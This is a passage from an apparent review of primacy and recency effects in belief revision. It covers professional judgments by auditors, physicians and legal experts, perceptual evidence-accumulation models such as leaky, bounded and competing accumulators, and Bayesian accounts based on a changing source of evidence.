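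The absence of a significant order effect for consistent evidence is weaker support for the model's prediction of no effect than it seems. If the four experiments were equal in size and each auditor saw one order, each experiment compared about 31 auditors per order, enough to reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more. Dillard, Kauffman and Spires (1991), in *Evidence order and belief revision in management accounting decisions*, gave business students four general cases and four accounting cases. Consistent evidence produced no order effect in the general cases but some recency in the accounting ones. The earlier experiments by Tubbs, Gaeth and colleagues also found recency with consistent evidence, so this prediction is much less well supported than the prediction of recency for mixed evidence.

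Koch and colleagues measured the recency effect for mixed evidence among auditors at a large German firm. In their first experiment, 161 auditors with an average of 10.9 years' experience read about a company in financial trouble, based on a real audit. They estimated how likely the company was to stay in business for the next twelve months (a going-concern judgment), then read two positive and two negative pieces of evidence and updated the estimate after each one. The estimate rose by 8.4 percentage points when the positive evidence came last and fell by 4.0 points when the negative evidence came last, a recency effect of 12.4 points.

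### One judgment at the end of an audit

Results vary more when auditors judge only once. Kennedy (1993), in *Debiasing Audit Judgment with Accountability*, found recency among MBA students but no order effect among professional auditors. Both groups judged whether a company would survive from eight pieces of evidence averaging 13 words each.

The model can explain only part of this difference. The unfamiliar task would have been complex for the students, so the model predicts recency for them. The task would have been simple for the auditors, so the model predicts primacy, but they showed no order effect.

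In the second experiment by Koch and colleagues, 92 auditors also saw eight pieces of evidence and gave one judgment at the end, but the pieces averaged about 73 words and came with extensive background information. These auditors did show recency. Their estimate rose by 0.8 points when the positive evidence came last and fell by 10.9 points when the negative evidence came last, a difference of 11.7 points. Koch and colleagues attribute the contrast with Kennedy's result to their task's heavier mental load. That fits the model, although the two studies also used different cases and auditors from different countries.

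Kahle, Pinsker and Pennington (2005), in *Belief Revision in Accounting*, reviewed studies that had applied the model to auditing, tax and financial accounting. In a later review, *The Effects of Time Pressure on Belief Revision in Accounting*, Pietsch and Messier (2017) concluded that this research generally confirmed the predicted recency effects. The prediction has held most consistently when people respond step by step, while results for a single final judgment vary with task complexity and effort. However, Anderson and Maletta (1999) reported primacy among auditors.

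Kahle and colleagues found that most studies examined influences such as experience and complexity one at a time, which makes conflicting results hard to explain. Trotman and Wright had already written in *Order effects and recency* (2000) that the evidence on when auditors show recency was mixed, and two studies published alongside their paper did not settle the question.

### Physicians

In *Clinical Diagnosis and the Order of Information* (1998), Bergus, Chapman and colleagues sent a short questionnaire to 400 randomly selected family physicians, and 315 returned usable answers. The questionnaire described a young woman with painful urination. Her medical history and physical examination suggested a urinary tract infection, but her laboratory results did not. Half the physicians received the laboratory results last, and the others first. All estimated the probability of infection after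 each step.

Both groups began at about 67%. *A quantum probability model of causal reasoning* (2012), which fits a quantum model to these data, reports that one group's estimate rose to 78% after the history and examination, then fell to 51% after the laboratory results. The other group's estimate fell to 44% after the laboratory results, then rose to 59% after the history and examination. The same facts therefore led to final estimates 8 points apart.

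These intermediate estimates allow a closer test of the belief-adjustment model. If sensitivity is constant, a positive item should remove the same fraction of doubt, and a negative item the same fraction of belief, wherever it appears in the sequence. The table shows these fractions for the physicians and for the auditors in the first experiment by Koch and colleagues. That experiment split the auditors into halves by how skeptically they said they examine evidence. The calculation uses group averages and assumes that both halves started from the average estimate for their evidence order.

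| Group and evidence | Fraction removed when the evidence came first | Fraction removed when it came last |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians, history and examination (positive) | 33% | 27% |
| Physicians, laboratory results (negative) | 34% | 35% |
| Less skeptical auditors, positive evidence | 46% | 47% |
| Less skeptical auditors, negative evidence | 35% | 36% |
| More skeptical auditors, positive evidence | 42% | 40% |
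| More skeptical auditors, negative evidence | 39% | 31% |

In four of the six rows, the two fractions are within two percentage points of each other, as the model predicts. In the other two, the evidence clearly had less effect when it came last than the model predicted, so recency was also weaker than predicted. From the fractions for evidence that came first, the model predicts a difference of 11 points between the physicians' final estimates instead of 8.

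Bayes' rule fits the less skeptical auditors worse. To match their averages, the positive evidence would need a likelihood ratio of about 2.6 when it came first and 3.5 when it came last. So the model describes these professionals much better than it describes the people in Sarnoff's card experiment. However, Sarnoff also showed that a smooth average can hide a minority with a large bias, and these averages could hide one too.

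An earlier experiment, reported in *Order of Information Affects Clinical Judgment* (Chapman, Bergus and Elstein, 1996), is harder to classify. Physicians read about a patient with a history of lung cancer, a brief neurological disturbance and a normal brain scan, and estimated the probabilities of a brain tumor and of a transient ischemic attack, a temporary interruption of blood flow to the brain. They thought an ischemic attack less likely when the cancer history came at the end of the case than when it came at the beginning.

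This recency appeared both when physicians judged step by step and when they judged once at the end. The model predicts primacy for a single final judgment only if the task is simple. Chapman and colleagues took it to predict primacy without that condition and concluded that the result contradicts the model. The task may have been simple for experienced physicians, who are familiar with such cases, but the model has no independent measure of complexity that could settle this.

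### Air defense and legal evidence

Adelman and colleagues studied US Army officers who operated Patriot air-defense missiles as they identified aircraft in a simulator and decided whether to engage them. In the talk *Demonstrating the Effect of Context on the Information Processing*, Adelman argued that experienced officers can interpret the same information differently when it arrives in a different order. On this account, officers show primacy if they can explain away the latest information and recency if they cannot. Adelman reported support for this in both individuals and two-person teams.

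Suppose an aircraft first behaves like a friendly one and then leaves its expected route. An officer who can attribute the change to bad weather may still identify the aircraft as friendly, but an officer without such an explanation may change the identification. Reinterpreting later evidence in this way resembles Asch's changed-meaning explanation, which the belief-adjustment model leaves out.

Results from legal studies are also mixed. Wojciechowski and colleagues found recency in an experiment that used Polish criminal cases and included 80 legal professionals as participants. Bond and colleagues cite research in which jurors' final verdicts tended to agree with their early opinions. This agreement alone does not show primacy, because a juror who judged the evidence correctly from the start would also end with the same verdict.

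Professionals disagree about the best order for reviewing evidence. Otgaar, De Beuf and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, asked 52 legal psychologists, with a median of 14 years' experience as expert witnesses, to imagine assessing a child's statement in a fictional sexual abuse case. The file contained a recording of the child's police interview, a transcript of the interview and a statement by the suspect. Nineteen would have read the transcript, then watched the recording and then read the suspect's statement. Sixteen would have watched the recording before reading the transcript, again leaving the suspect's statement until last. The study did not test whether the order affected their conclusions.

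Those who favored starting with the recording called it the most accurate evidence. Others worried that the child's visible emotions would bias them. Otgaar and colleagues favor starting with the recording, based on *Linear Sequential Unmasking-Expanded*, a procedure in which forensic experts should start with the evidence under assessment and add background information later, giving priority to material that is objective, relevant and unlikely to cause bias.

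Putting the most objective evidence first is a sensible precaution if early information shapes how experts interpret everything else. But if experts show recency, this order could give that evidence too little influence on the final judgment. A fixed order would make experts more consistent with one another, but not necessarily more accurate.

### Recency in longer series

Some of these studies use sequences of evidence long enough for the model to predict a tendency toward primacy. *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes* reports an experiment in which 77 professional regulators and 86 students judged whether the head of a bankrupt organization was guilty of mismanagement. They read 18 pieces of information, nine suggesting guilt and nine suggesting innocence. They could not take notes or go back, and they gave one judgment at the end.

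Participants judged guilt as more likely when they read the incriminating evidence last. This recency effect was slightly larger among the regulators than among the students, even though the regulators remembered the case more accurately. Almost half of the regulators recalled the information without mistakes, compared with 8% of the students.

The researchers based the experiment on Tetlock's study of accountability, which had found primacy. Tetlock gave participants two minutes to think about the evidence, whereas the regulators and students judged it immediately. Miller and Campbell's lawsuit experiment also suggests that a delay can favor early evidence, but Tetlock's study also used different cases and participants.

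Three further studies of nonprofessional investors, by Pinsker and by Daigle and colleagues, also found recency in long series. Pietsch and Messier, who describe these studies, suggest that the items were too simple to tire people. The model predicts only a tendency toward primacy, so these results do not refute it, but they show that 17 or more items are not enough to make primacy the usual result.

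### Does experience help?

Messier and Tubbs (1994), in *Recency effects in belief revision*, found that audit experience reduced recency. The proposed reason, as Pietsch and Messier explain it, is that experienced auditors are more confident in their initial opinion, so new evidence affects them less. This explanation resembles Morton's theory about confidence, although Morton's predictions failed for experienced auditors.

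Other researchers found no benefit from experience. Jensen, Lew and Chan (1996), in *Order effects and the extent of substantive testing*, gave 57 auditors two positive and two negative pieces of evidence about a company's internal controls. Recency was no smaller among the more experienced auditors. *Are Spanish auditors skeptical in going concern evaluations?* compared 81 auditors with 104 postgraduate students and found no less recency among the auditors. Chapman and colleagues found recency in both more and less experienced physicians.

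Experienced professionals can show a stronger order effect than inexperienced ones. In *Tax Professionals Belief Revision* (1992), Pei, Reckers and Wyndelts asked tax professionals to assess tax treatments whose correctness was unclear. The order of the information affected only the experienced professionals, and the client's preference affected only the inexperienced ones. Experience may have made professionals less willing to please a client and more responsive to the evidence, and therefore more open to the effects of its order.

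Knowledge of the particular subject may matter more than years in the profession. Koch and colleagues found that general audit experience did not reduce recency, but experience with the company's industry, steel, did. Each additional point on a seven-point scale of industry experience was associated with about 4 percentage points less recency. Industry experience was one of several personal characteristics they examined, and it did not reduce recency in their second experiment, so the result could be due to chance.

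Experience may also do less to reduce recency when the task is difficult. Pietsch and Messier cite an experiment by Arnold and colleagues in which experience did not reduce recency when auditors had a lot of information to process. They also report that Kahle and colleagues saw recency in short series as a problem of effort more than of experience.

### Accountability, documentation and review

That conclusion draws on Kennedy's earlier distinction between biases that arise because people save effort and biases that come from the knowledge or memories they use. A reason to work harder should reduce the first kind but not the second. Kennedy therefore expected accountability to reduce recency but not the "curse of knowledge", the difficulty of ignoring information one already has.

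As predicted, accountability eliminated recency among the MBA students but did not reduce the curse of knowledge in either students or auditors. However, the auditors had shown no recency even without accountability, so the experiment could not test whether accountability would remove it in professionals. Kennedy suggested that auditors were used to being accountable and had carried the habit into the experiment. If so, the habit did not prevent recency among the auditors whom Koch and colleagues tested on a more demanding task.

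*Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes* tested professionals more directly. In a third group of 85 judges and other legal professionals, those who expected to explain their judgment face to face recalled more of the evidence and made fewer mistakes. According to the abstract, accountability also prevented recency. But the reported comparison of evidence orders comes from the first two groups, in which some participants had missed the accountability instructions. The evidence that accountability improves professionals' recall is therefore stronger than the evidence that it removes their order effects.

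Requiring people to write down their evidence may have a similar benefit. Pietsch and Messier describe an experiment by Cushing and Ahlawat in which auditors showed recency only when they had no documentation requirement. The timing of the documentation could matter, because a record written after a decision could favor the evidence that supports that decision. Ricchiute (1998), in *Evidence, Memory, and Causal Order in a Complex Audit Decision Task*, investigated memory bias when a senior auditor makes an initial decision and then documents the evidence.

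Ashton and Kennedy (2002), in *Eliminating recency with self‐review*, found recency in staff auditors' going-concern judgments and eliminated it with a simple self-review technique. This is more direct evidence than Kennedy's earlier experiment because the auditors showed recency when they did not use the technique. Ashton and Kennedy also warn that senior auditors often start from their staff's judgments, so an order effect in those judgments may survive later review. Messier and Tubbs found only weak support for their prediction about how a reviewer's experience would affect recency inherited from a subordinate.

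Studies of groups have had promising but mixed results. In *AN ANALYSIS OF GROUP INFLUENCES ON GOING CONCERN AUDITOR JUDGMENTS* (2003), Ahlawat and Fogarty found recency in individual auditors but no important recency effect in groups. The groups also made less extreme judgments and were more confident in them. Averaging the members' judgments would not remove recency if they all saw the evidence in the same order, because their judgments would be biased in the same direction. Discussion may instead have reminded members of evidence they had neglected.

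Reckers and Schultz (1993) gave some of their 99 audit seniors assistance from a group. The assisted seniors' judgments followed professional standards more closely, but order effects persisted when the case contained few signs of fraud. *Analyzing the recency effects on long series audit information* reports that group discussion improved the judgments of accounting students who received evidence in sequence. Discussion did not remove recency when students received all the evidence at once, with positive evidence before negative.

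Koch and colleagues looked for existing differences between auditors rather than testing a remedy. In their first experiment, recency was 16.5 points among auditors who scored below the median on skeptical examination of evidence and 7.6 points among those above it. The main test of this difference did not reach the usual significance threshold (p = 0.087). Choosing more skeptical auditors might reduce recency, but the more skeptical half still showed it.

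### When a changed belief changes the decision

An order effect on professionals' beliefs matters most if it changes what they do. Many decisions depend on whether a belief crosses a threshold, so the same shift in belief can have a large effect on what they do or almost none.

In the first experiment by Koch and colleagues, auditors' final estimates of the company's chance of survival averaged 63% when the positive evidence came last and 49% when the negative evidence came last, with standard deviations of about 20 points. Suppose that auditors issued a warning whenever their estimate was below 50%, and that the estimates were normally distributed. About 25% would issue a warning in the first order and 53% in the second. With a threshold of 20%, only 2% and 7% would. These thresholds are hypothetical, but they show why a clear effect on beliefs may be hard to detect in decisions.

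Dillard and colleagues found that mixed evidence produced recency in the business students' beliefs but did not consistently affect the actions they chose. Among professionals, however, the order of evidence has often affected decisions too. The Spanish auditors issued less severe reports when the favorable evidence came last. Adelman and Bresnick (1995), in *Examining the Effect of Information Sequence*, found that under certain conditions, presenting the same information in a different order changed Patriot officers' engagement actions.

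Factors other than belief can also affect a decision. In *The influence of information presentation order on professional tax judgment* (1990), Pei and colleagues asked tax professionals how reasonable a tax treatment was and whether they would recommend it to a client. Order affected both answers, but the professionals' own attitudes affected only their recommendations, so two people with the same belief could give a client different advice. In Ashton and Kennedy's experiment, reviewing their own work made auditors less likely to choose an audit report that conflicted with their going-concern judgment.

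## Early and late weighting in perceptual decisions

Perception researchers study order effects that arise within seconds. A person or animal sees or hears a stream of noisy samples and then makes one choice. The stream may be a cloud of moving dots, as in the experiment by Busemeyer and colleagues, or clicks from two speakers, where the task is to choose the side that played more. The samples come too quickly to consider separately. Each person completes hundreds or thousands of trials, so researchers can estimate the position weight of each part of the stream, which would be impractical with audits or criminal cases.

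### Measuring the weight of each moment

The usual method is the same regression as for slower judgments, except that it predicts choices instead of ratings. If e₁ to eₙ are the amounts by which successive samples favor "right" over "left", the equation is:

log odds of choosing right = bias + w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₙeₙ

Each trial supplies only one choice, and a single sample rarely decides it, so the estimates need many trials.

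Another method, reverse correlation, uses trials in which the dots have no overall direction. By chance, slightly more dots move right at some moments and left at others. Researchers group the trials by choice, "right" or "left", and compare the two groups' average motion at each moment. A large gap between the averages at a given moment means that motion at that point influenced the choice.

Researchers can also add a brief pulse of extra evidence at a chosen time and measure how much it shifts choices. Bronfman, Brezis and Usher (2016), in *Non-monotonic Temporal-Weighting Indicates a Dynamically Modulated Evidence-Integration Mechanism*, calculated from simulations that this method needs about a tenth as many trials as a regression on random fluctuations.

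### Leaky and unstable accumulation

Most theories of these tasks assume that the brain keeps a running total, x, of the evidence for one option over the other. A simple equation for the total is:

dx = (λx + input) dt + noise

The sign of the total, x, at the end determines the choice. If λ is zero, x only accumulates the input. Otherwise, x also changes on its own, at a rate proportional to its current value.

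The position weights follow directly. Suppose an input arrives at time t and raises the total by one unit. With no further input or noise, that unit changes at the rate λx, so it becomes exp(λs) after s seconds. The effects of separate inputs add up, so at the end of the trial, T, an input from time t has a weight of:

exp(λ(T − t))

A negative λ is a leak, which produces recency because early inputs have had longer to decay. For example, in a two-second trial with λ = −1 per second, three right clicks at 0.5 seconds have a weight of exp(−1.5), or 0.22 each, and contribute 0.67 in total. Two left clicks at 1.5 seconds have a weight of exp(−0.5), or 0.61 each, and contribute 1.21. The choice is "left", although there were more clicks on the right.

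A positive λ makes the total unstable because any early lead grows, which produces primacy. Suppose λ = +1 per second, with two right clicks after half a second and three left clicks after a second and a half. The right clicks each have a weight of exp(1.5), or 4.48, and together contribute 8.96. The left clicks each have a weight of 1.65 and together contribute 4.95. The choice is "right", which is again wrong.

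The same formula describes some slower judgments if λ is measured per item instead of per second. For example, Benjamin's average exponent of 0.88 for how fully people use their existing belief corresponds to a leak of λ = ln(0.88), or about −0.13 per item.

Anderson's declining attention would also produce falling weights, because later samples would enter the total with less force, so falling weights do not prove that the total is unstable. *Counting on Thinking* (2026), a study of language models, notes that a profile of weights by position combines the weight an input receives on arrival with how well it is retained afterwards, and cannot separate the two. A silent gap before the response could help distinguish these explanations, because a leaky total would shrink toward neutral during the gap, an unstable one would grow, and a total shaped only by attention would stay the same.

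### Primacy from stopping early

Primacy can also arise without instability if people stop accumulating evidence once the total reaches a bound. Suppose someone decides as soon as one side leads by three clicks. If three right clicks come first, any number of left clicks afterwards makes no difference. The weights averaged over many trials decline gradually because the time at which the total reaches the bound varies from trial to trial. If it has reached the bound by the halfway point in 40% of trials, later evidence can affect the choice in only the other 60%.

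Kiani, Hanks and Shadlen (2008), in *Bounded Integration in Parietal Cortex Underlies Decisions*, tested this idea with two monkeys. The monkeys watched moving dots for 80 to 1,500 milliseconds, then looked toward one of two targets to report the direction. If they accumulated all the evidence perfectly, their sensitivity should have grown with the square root of viewing time, doubling whenever viewing time quadrupled. It grew at about this rate for the first 420 milliseconds and more slowly after that.

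Either a leak or a bound could explain the slowdown, and both models fitted the monkeys' accuracy well, but they predict opposite patterns of position weights. With the leak that Kiani and colleagues fitted, motion 700 milliseconds before the end would keep only about 10% of its weight, whereas with a bound the early motion should matter most.

The weights of evidence at different positions in the sequence supported the bound. In 1,811 trials that lasted more than 700 milliseconds and had no overall direction of motion, early fluctuations predicted the choice much better than late ones. Kiani and colleagues then added a weak 200-millisecond pulse of motion to 18,017 trials with one of the monkeys. In trials of at least 700 milliseconds, early pulses shifted the monkey's choices, but pulses in the last half of the range of pulse times had no detectable effect.

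These results count against a simple leak, but an unstable total would also give early motion more weight. Researchers needed a more detailed model of how one option wins to distinguish the effects of a bound from those of instability.

### Leak and competition

Marius Usher and James McClelland proposed such a model in *The time course of perceptual choice* (2001). Their leaky competing accumulator has a separate total for each option. Each total leaks and also suppresses the other:

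change in x₁ = I₁ − kx₁ − βx₂ + noise

change in x₂ = I₂ − kx₂ − βx₁ + noise

Here I₁ and I₂ are the inputs for the two options, k is the leak and β is the strength of the suppression, called mutual inhibition. Neither total can fall below zero, because each represents the activity of a group of neurons, which cannot be negative.

While both totals are above zero, subtracting the second equation from the first gives:

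change in (x₁ − x₂) = (I₁ − I₂) + (β − k)(x₁ − x₂) + noise

This is the earlier equation with λ = β − k. It produces recency when the leak is stronger than the inhibition, primacy when the inhibition is stronger, and flat weights when the two are equal.

Because the totals cannot fall below zero, the same person can, with suitable parameter values, show primacy in short trials and recency in long ones. Suppose inhibition is moderately stronger than the leak, and the evidence favors the first option for half the trial and the second option for the rest. In a short trial, the first option suppresses the second, which has too little time to recover. In a long trial, the second total reaches zero before the evidence changes. It then stops inhibiting the first total, which levels off. The second half of the trial is long enough for the first total to decay and the second to overtake it.

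A bound cannot produce this reversal. Evidence counts fully until the total reaches the bound and is ignored afterwards, so late evidence can never have more influence than early evidence. Self-reinforcement without the floor cannot produce it either, because an early lead would keep growing.

Tsetsos, Gao and colleagues (2012), in *Using time-varying evidence to test models of decision dynamics*, looked for the reversal in people. Some trials had coherent motion only in the first half, others had it only in the second half, and in some the direction switched halfway. Three people first did the task under time pressure, with 300 milliseconds to respond after a signal. All three showed primacy, and on average they were 11 percentage points more accurate when the coherent motion came in the first half. Seven others had one second to respond and saw relatively more long trials, and their average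 advantage for early motion was only 2 points.

Two of the ten people, one in the first group and one in the second, showed signs of the reversal. Their primacy weakened or turned into recency as the trials became longer. Both models fitted the other two people in the first group about equally well. Tsetsos and colleagues therefore showed that a bound cannot explain everyone's primacy, but they could not establish which mechanism most people use.

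The smaller primacy effect in the second group suggests that people settle on an answer early when they may have to give it at any moment. But the response deadline may not have been responsible, because Tsetsos and colleagues found about as much primacy with a deadline of 500 milliseconds as with 300. The greater share of long trials, or differences in practice, could also explain the change.

### Nearly flat weights in rats and people

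Brunton, Botvinick and Brody (2013), in *Rats and Humans Can Optimally Accumulate Evidence for Decision-Making*, found little sign of leak or instability. Nineteen rats and three people heard clicks on the left and right and chose the side with more clicks. Four other people did a visual version with flashing bars. The researchers knew the exact time of every click or flash, so they could fit a detailed model to each choice. Its parameters included the height of a bound, the noise in each pulse, the noise that built up in the running total, and λ.

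For a typical rat, λ was indistinguishable from zero, and clicks from all parts of the trial had similar influence. The bound was so high in most rats and people that it made little difference. In 13 of the 19 rats and all seven people, the best estimate of the noise from holding the running total in memory was zero, so their errors came mainly from taking in each new pulse.

The estimates of λ allow for uneven weighting in individuals. The absolute value of λ averaged 0.91 per second in rats and 0.23 per second in people, and the longest trials lasted one second for rats and four seconds for people. In such a trial, a leak of average size would reduce the weight of the first pulse to about 40% of the last one's, and an instability of the same size would raise it to about 2.5 times the last one's. These averages probably exaggerate the typical bias, because random errors in estimating λ cannot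 cancel out once the sign is removed. Still, the results fit roughly even weighting on average better than perfectly even weighting in every individual.

A difference in the tasks may help explain why Kiani's monkeys showed primacy and Brunton's rats did not. The monkeys could not tell when a trial would end, and most trials were short, so they had reason to have an answer ready early. The rats had to keep their noses in a port for a fixed time, and the clicks always came in the last part of it. But no experiment discussed here changed only this feature.

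### Profiles that change with duration

A constant λ can produce rising, falling or flat weights, but never a U shape. Bronfman and colleagues found a U shape by extending the trials. Thirteen people watched two disks flicker in brightness for one, two or three seconds and judged which was brighter overall. The researchers divided each trial into five equal windows and changed the evidence in one window at a time.

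In the one-second and two-second trials, the first window had more influence than the second window, a primacy effect. In the three-second trials, the first and last windows both had more influence than the second window. Two further experiments with ten people each replicated the result.

In the two repeat experiments, 13 of the 20 people individually gave the second window less weight than both the first and the last. If the three windows mattered equally, about 7 would be expected to do so by chance. This suggests that the U shape in the average does not come only from combining people who showed primacy with others who showed recency.

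To explain the change with duration, Bronfman and colleagues let the leak grow and the inhibition weaken during each trial. With their best-fitting values, λ starts at +0.06 per tenth-of-a-second step, falls by 0.0035 at each step, and becomes negative after about 1.7 seconds. An input's position weight is then the exponential of the sum of λ over all steps from its arrival to the end of the trial. The table gives these weights for four durations, calculated without noise or the floor at zero.

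| Length of the trial | Weight at the start | Weight in the middle | Weight at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1.53 | 1.18 | 1 |
| 2 seconds | 1.65 | 1.08 | 1 |
| 3 seconds | 1.25 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 5 seconds | 0.25 | 0.17 | 1 |

λ is positive for the first 1.7 seconds, so inputs in that period gain weight, and the earliest gain the most. After that, the accumulated total leaks away. A short trial ends before the leak matters, a three-second trial produces a U-shaped weighting, and a five-second trial should produce strong recency. The five-second result is a prediction, because Bronfman and colleagues did not test trials of that length.

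Uneven weights also reduced accuracy. Across all 33 people, those whose weights were farther from flat were less accurate in three-second trials (correlation −0.5). Accuracy fell from roughly 85% among the least biased to 70% among the most biased.

More recent studies often allow for both primacy and recency. *Overt visual attention modulates decision-related signals in the frontal cortex* (2026) uses a weighting function with one parameter for each bias and a minimum weight for every sample. Such a function can describe a U-shaped pattern of weights, but it does not explain what causes the pattern.

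### Differences between people and tasks

Individual differences also appeared in the early work. In an experiment by Usher and McClelland that Tsetsos and colleagues describe, six people watched a stream of the letters S and H and reported which was more common. When both letters appeared equally often but one was more common early and the other late, two people favored the early letter, two favored the late one, and two showed little bias.

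These differences may be fairly general traits. *People display consistent recency and primacy effects in behavior and neural activity* (2025) reports that people who showed more recency in a perceptual task also showed more in a task about value. Participants continuously updated an estimate of the average, and most showed substantial recency but little primacy. People usually show recency in slower experiments too when they respond after every item.

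*Audiovisual decision making and sensory evidence weighting is not affected by impulsivity* (2025) found that early sights and sounds had a large influence on young adults' choices, but that impulsivity did not affect how they weighted the evidence. This result does not support the idea that primacy reflects impulsiveness.

*Recency effect disappears when information is integrated from independent perceptual sources* (2025) suggests that recency also depends on whether the evidence comes from one source or several. If so, a leak estimated from one stream of evidence may not apply to someone who combines several.

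Some people may not accumulate evidence at all. Someone who waits for the first strong sample and ignores the rest would show primacy, and would also do better in longer trials, because a strong sample has more time to appear. Bronfman and colleagues tested such a strategy, but it did not fit their data. However, *Differentiating between integration and non-integration strategies in perceptual decision making* stresses that people's strategies in these tasks are hard to infer, and recommends examining each person separately.

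### From seconds to hours

The rates measured in these experiments cannot apply unchanged to longer judgments, because they would produce more extreme weighting than people show when judging over minutes or hours. With a leak of 0.23 per second, the average size of λ among Brunton's human participants, evidence from a minute ago would have about a millionth of the weight of fresh evidence, and with an instability of the same size it would have about a million times the weight.

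Models of evidence weighting work better when they count items instead of seconds. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) applies an exponential weighting function, in which one parameter can produce recency, primacy or equal weights, to a reasoning task with separate rounds. Elapsed time also seems to matter less than a leak per second would imply, since spreading the events over 24 days did not significantly change the order effect in Rottman and Zhang's main analysis.

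A bound could plausibly also apply to longer judgments, and it resembles "freezing" on a conclusion in Kruglanski's theory. But in Kiani's model, evidence that arrives after the bound is reached has no effect, however strong it is. Some of Asch's listeners abandoned their whole impression after a single dubious trait at the end of a list, so a bound on such judgments would have to allow sufficiently surprising evidence to change the conclusion.

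Other differences between the tasks are harder to reconcile. Each moment of dot motion means much the same as any other, and observers don't need to recall or interpret it. A witness's statement, however, can change the meaning of an earlier one, and a person can review the statements before deciding. A model that keeps only a single running total can't represent either process.

Practice may also matter, because people in perceptual experiments often complete hundreds of trials and learn whether they were right, so they can adapt their weights to the task. Both people and monkeys have come to weight late motion more heavily when the motion was, on average, stronger later in the trial. A leak can even be the best policy when the correct answer may change during a trial, as in *Rats adopt the optimal timescale for evidence integration in a dynamic environment*. Someone who judges a few long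 cases without feedback has much less opportunity to adapt.

The measurement methods are also difficult to apply to slower judgments. Kiani and colleagues based their reverse correlation on 1,811 long trials. If each judgment took an hour, one person would need about a year of full-time work to complete that many.

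## Adaptive and Bayesian explanations of primacy and recency

The argument that order should not matter holds only if the truth stays fixed while the evidence comes in. A deck of cards stays fixed during one round of an experiment, but a patient can get worse between two tests, and a company can recover between two audits. When such changes are possible, early evidence may describe a situation that no longer exists, so it is correct to give recent evidence more weight.

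Some theories treat order effects as sensible responses to a changing world or to limits on memory and perception. Others assume that people mostly follow Bayes' rule but make an error in one step.

### Evidence from a source that can change

Glaze, Kable and Gold (2015), in *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments*, derived the correct way to update when evidence comes from one of two sources and the source can switch. Suppose a hidden dealer draws cards from Deck A or Deck B and, before each draw, switches decks with probability H, the hazard rate. If p is the probability that the last card came from Deck A, the probability that the next one will is:

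(1 − H)p + H(1 − p)

The first term covers a dealer who was using Deck A and stayed with it, and the second covers one who was using Deck B and switched. Whenever H is below 0.5, this step pulls the belief part of the way toward 50%. The observer then adds the new card's log-likelihood ratio, λₙ, as usual. In log odds, the whole rule is:

Lₙ = ψ(Lₙ₋₁, H) + λₙ

ψ(L, H) = L + log[(1 − H)/H + exp(−L)] − log[(1 − H)/H + exp(L)]

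Here Lₙ is the log odds after n items, and ψ compresses the old log odds before the new evidence is added. If H is zero, ψ leaves the old log odds unchanged and the rule is ordinary Bayesian updating. If H is 0.5, ψ is always zero and Lₙ depends only on the newest item.

Between these extremes, the compression depends on how strong the belief is. Near 50%, it multiplies the old log odds by about 1 − 2H, which works like a leak. For strong beliefs, it limits the log odds to a ceiling of log[(1 − H)/H]. With H at 0.1, the ceiling corresponds to 90%, because even someone who is certain where the last card came from must allow a 10% chance of a switch.

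The next table applies the rule to Sarnoff's decks, in which the majority color makes up 60% of the cards. It shows the belief that the last card came from Deck A.

| Order of the cards | H = 0 | H = 0.1 | H = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| orange, blue, blue | 60% | 62% | 60% |
| blue, orange, blue | 60% | 58% | 60% |
| blue, blue, orange | 60% | 54% | 40% |

The log odds start at zero, and the first blue card raises them to 0.405. Compression lowers them to 0.323, and the second blue card raises them to 0.728. Compression then lowers them to 0.573, and the orange card lowers them to 0.168, which corresponds to the 54%. The rule produces recency because it compresses the first card's contribution twice and leaves the last card's uncompressed.

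The middle column matches the belief-adjustment model's predictions for these cards to the nearest percentage point. The model's contrast effect is an error when the deck is fixed, but it is almost exactly right for someone who expects the deck to be switched before one card in ten. Final beliefs in a short series may therefore not be enough to distinguish the contrast effect from an expectation that the deck will be switched.

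Neither explains Sarnoff's averages, which were nearly the same whether the orange card came first or second. Some participants favored Deck B after two blue cards and one orange one. An observer using this rule would have to expect a switch before nearly one card in five to do the same.

### How closely people adapt

Glaze and colleagues tested whether people adjust to how often the source of evidence actually changes. In one task, 48 people saw a star on a screen and judged which of two triangles had produced it. The source switched at one of seven rates, from 5% to 95% of trials, and each rate lasted 1,000 trials. The participants were not told the rates.

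The researchers estimated the hazard rate implied by each person's choices. This implied rate rose with the true rate in 47 of the 48 people, but usually by too little. The median slope was 0.40, so a rise of 10 percentage points in the true rate raised the implied rate by about 4. The implied rates were too close to 0.5, the rate at which past evidence is irrelevant, so people discounted old evidence too much when switches were rare. Practice did not correct this, since the slope was 0.37 in the last 200 trials of each block. The slope was 0.56 in blocks that began with feedback.

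In a second task, 13 people watched moving dots and reported the dots' final direction. The direction reversed an average of 0.1 times per second in one session and 2 times per second in the other. People's choices implied that they expected 0.37 and 1.13 reversals per second, respectively, which was too many for the slow session and too few for the fast one.

Expecting change makes people less accurate when nothing changes. When the evidence in the triangles task was weak and switches were rare, people were right on 81% of trials without a switch and 50% of trials just after one. When switches were frequent, they were right on 57% and 74%, respectively.

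Even imperfect adaptation can be better than a simple rule. *Individual differences in belief updating and phasic arousal* tested a community sample on a task in which the source of the evidence changed. About 77% of participants were more accurate than a strategy of weighting all the evidence equally, and 88% were more accurate than a strategy of following the last sample.

Glaze and colleagues suggest that expecting change could also explain leaky weighting in laboratory tasks where nothing changes. Few things outside a laboratory are perfectly stable, so people may not fully believe that the source is fixed. This is plausible, but recency in a stable task is not itself evidence that people expected a change.

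### Underweighting an existing belief

Base-rate neglect is the tendency to give too little weight to what one knew before the latest evidence. In a well-known problem, 85% of a city's taxis are blue and 15% are green. A witness who identifies colors correctly 80% of the time reports that a green taxi caused an accident. The probability that it was green is about 41%, but in an experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel the most common answer was 80%, which is the witness's accuracy with no adjustment for the proportions of taxis.

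Most people neglect the prior only partly, which researchers express as a weight below 1 on the prior log odds. In a sequence, each new belief becomes the prior for the next item, so earlier items are discounted repeatedly. With a weight of 0.9, the first of ten items is discounted nine times and has 0.9⁹, or about 39%, of the last item's influence. With 0.88, the average weight Benjamin calculated from sequential experiments, it would have about 32%. A leak in evidence accumulation also produces exponential weights like these.

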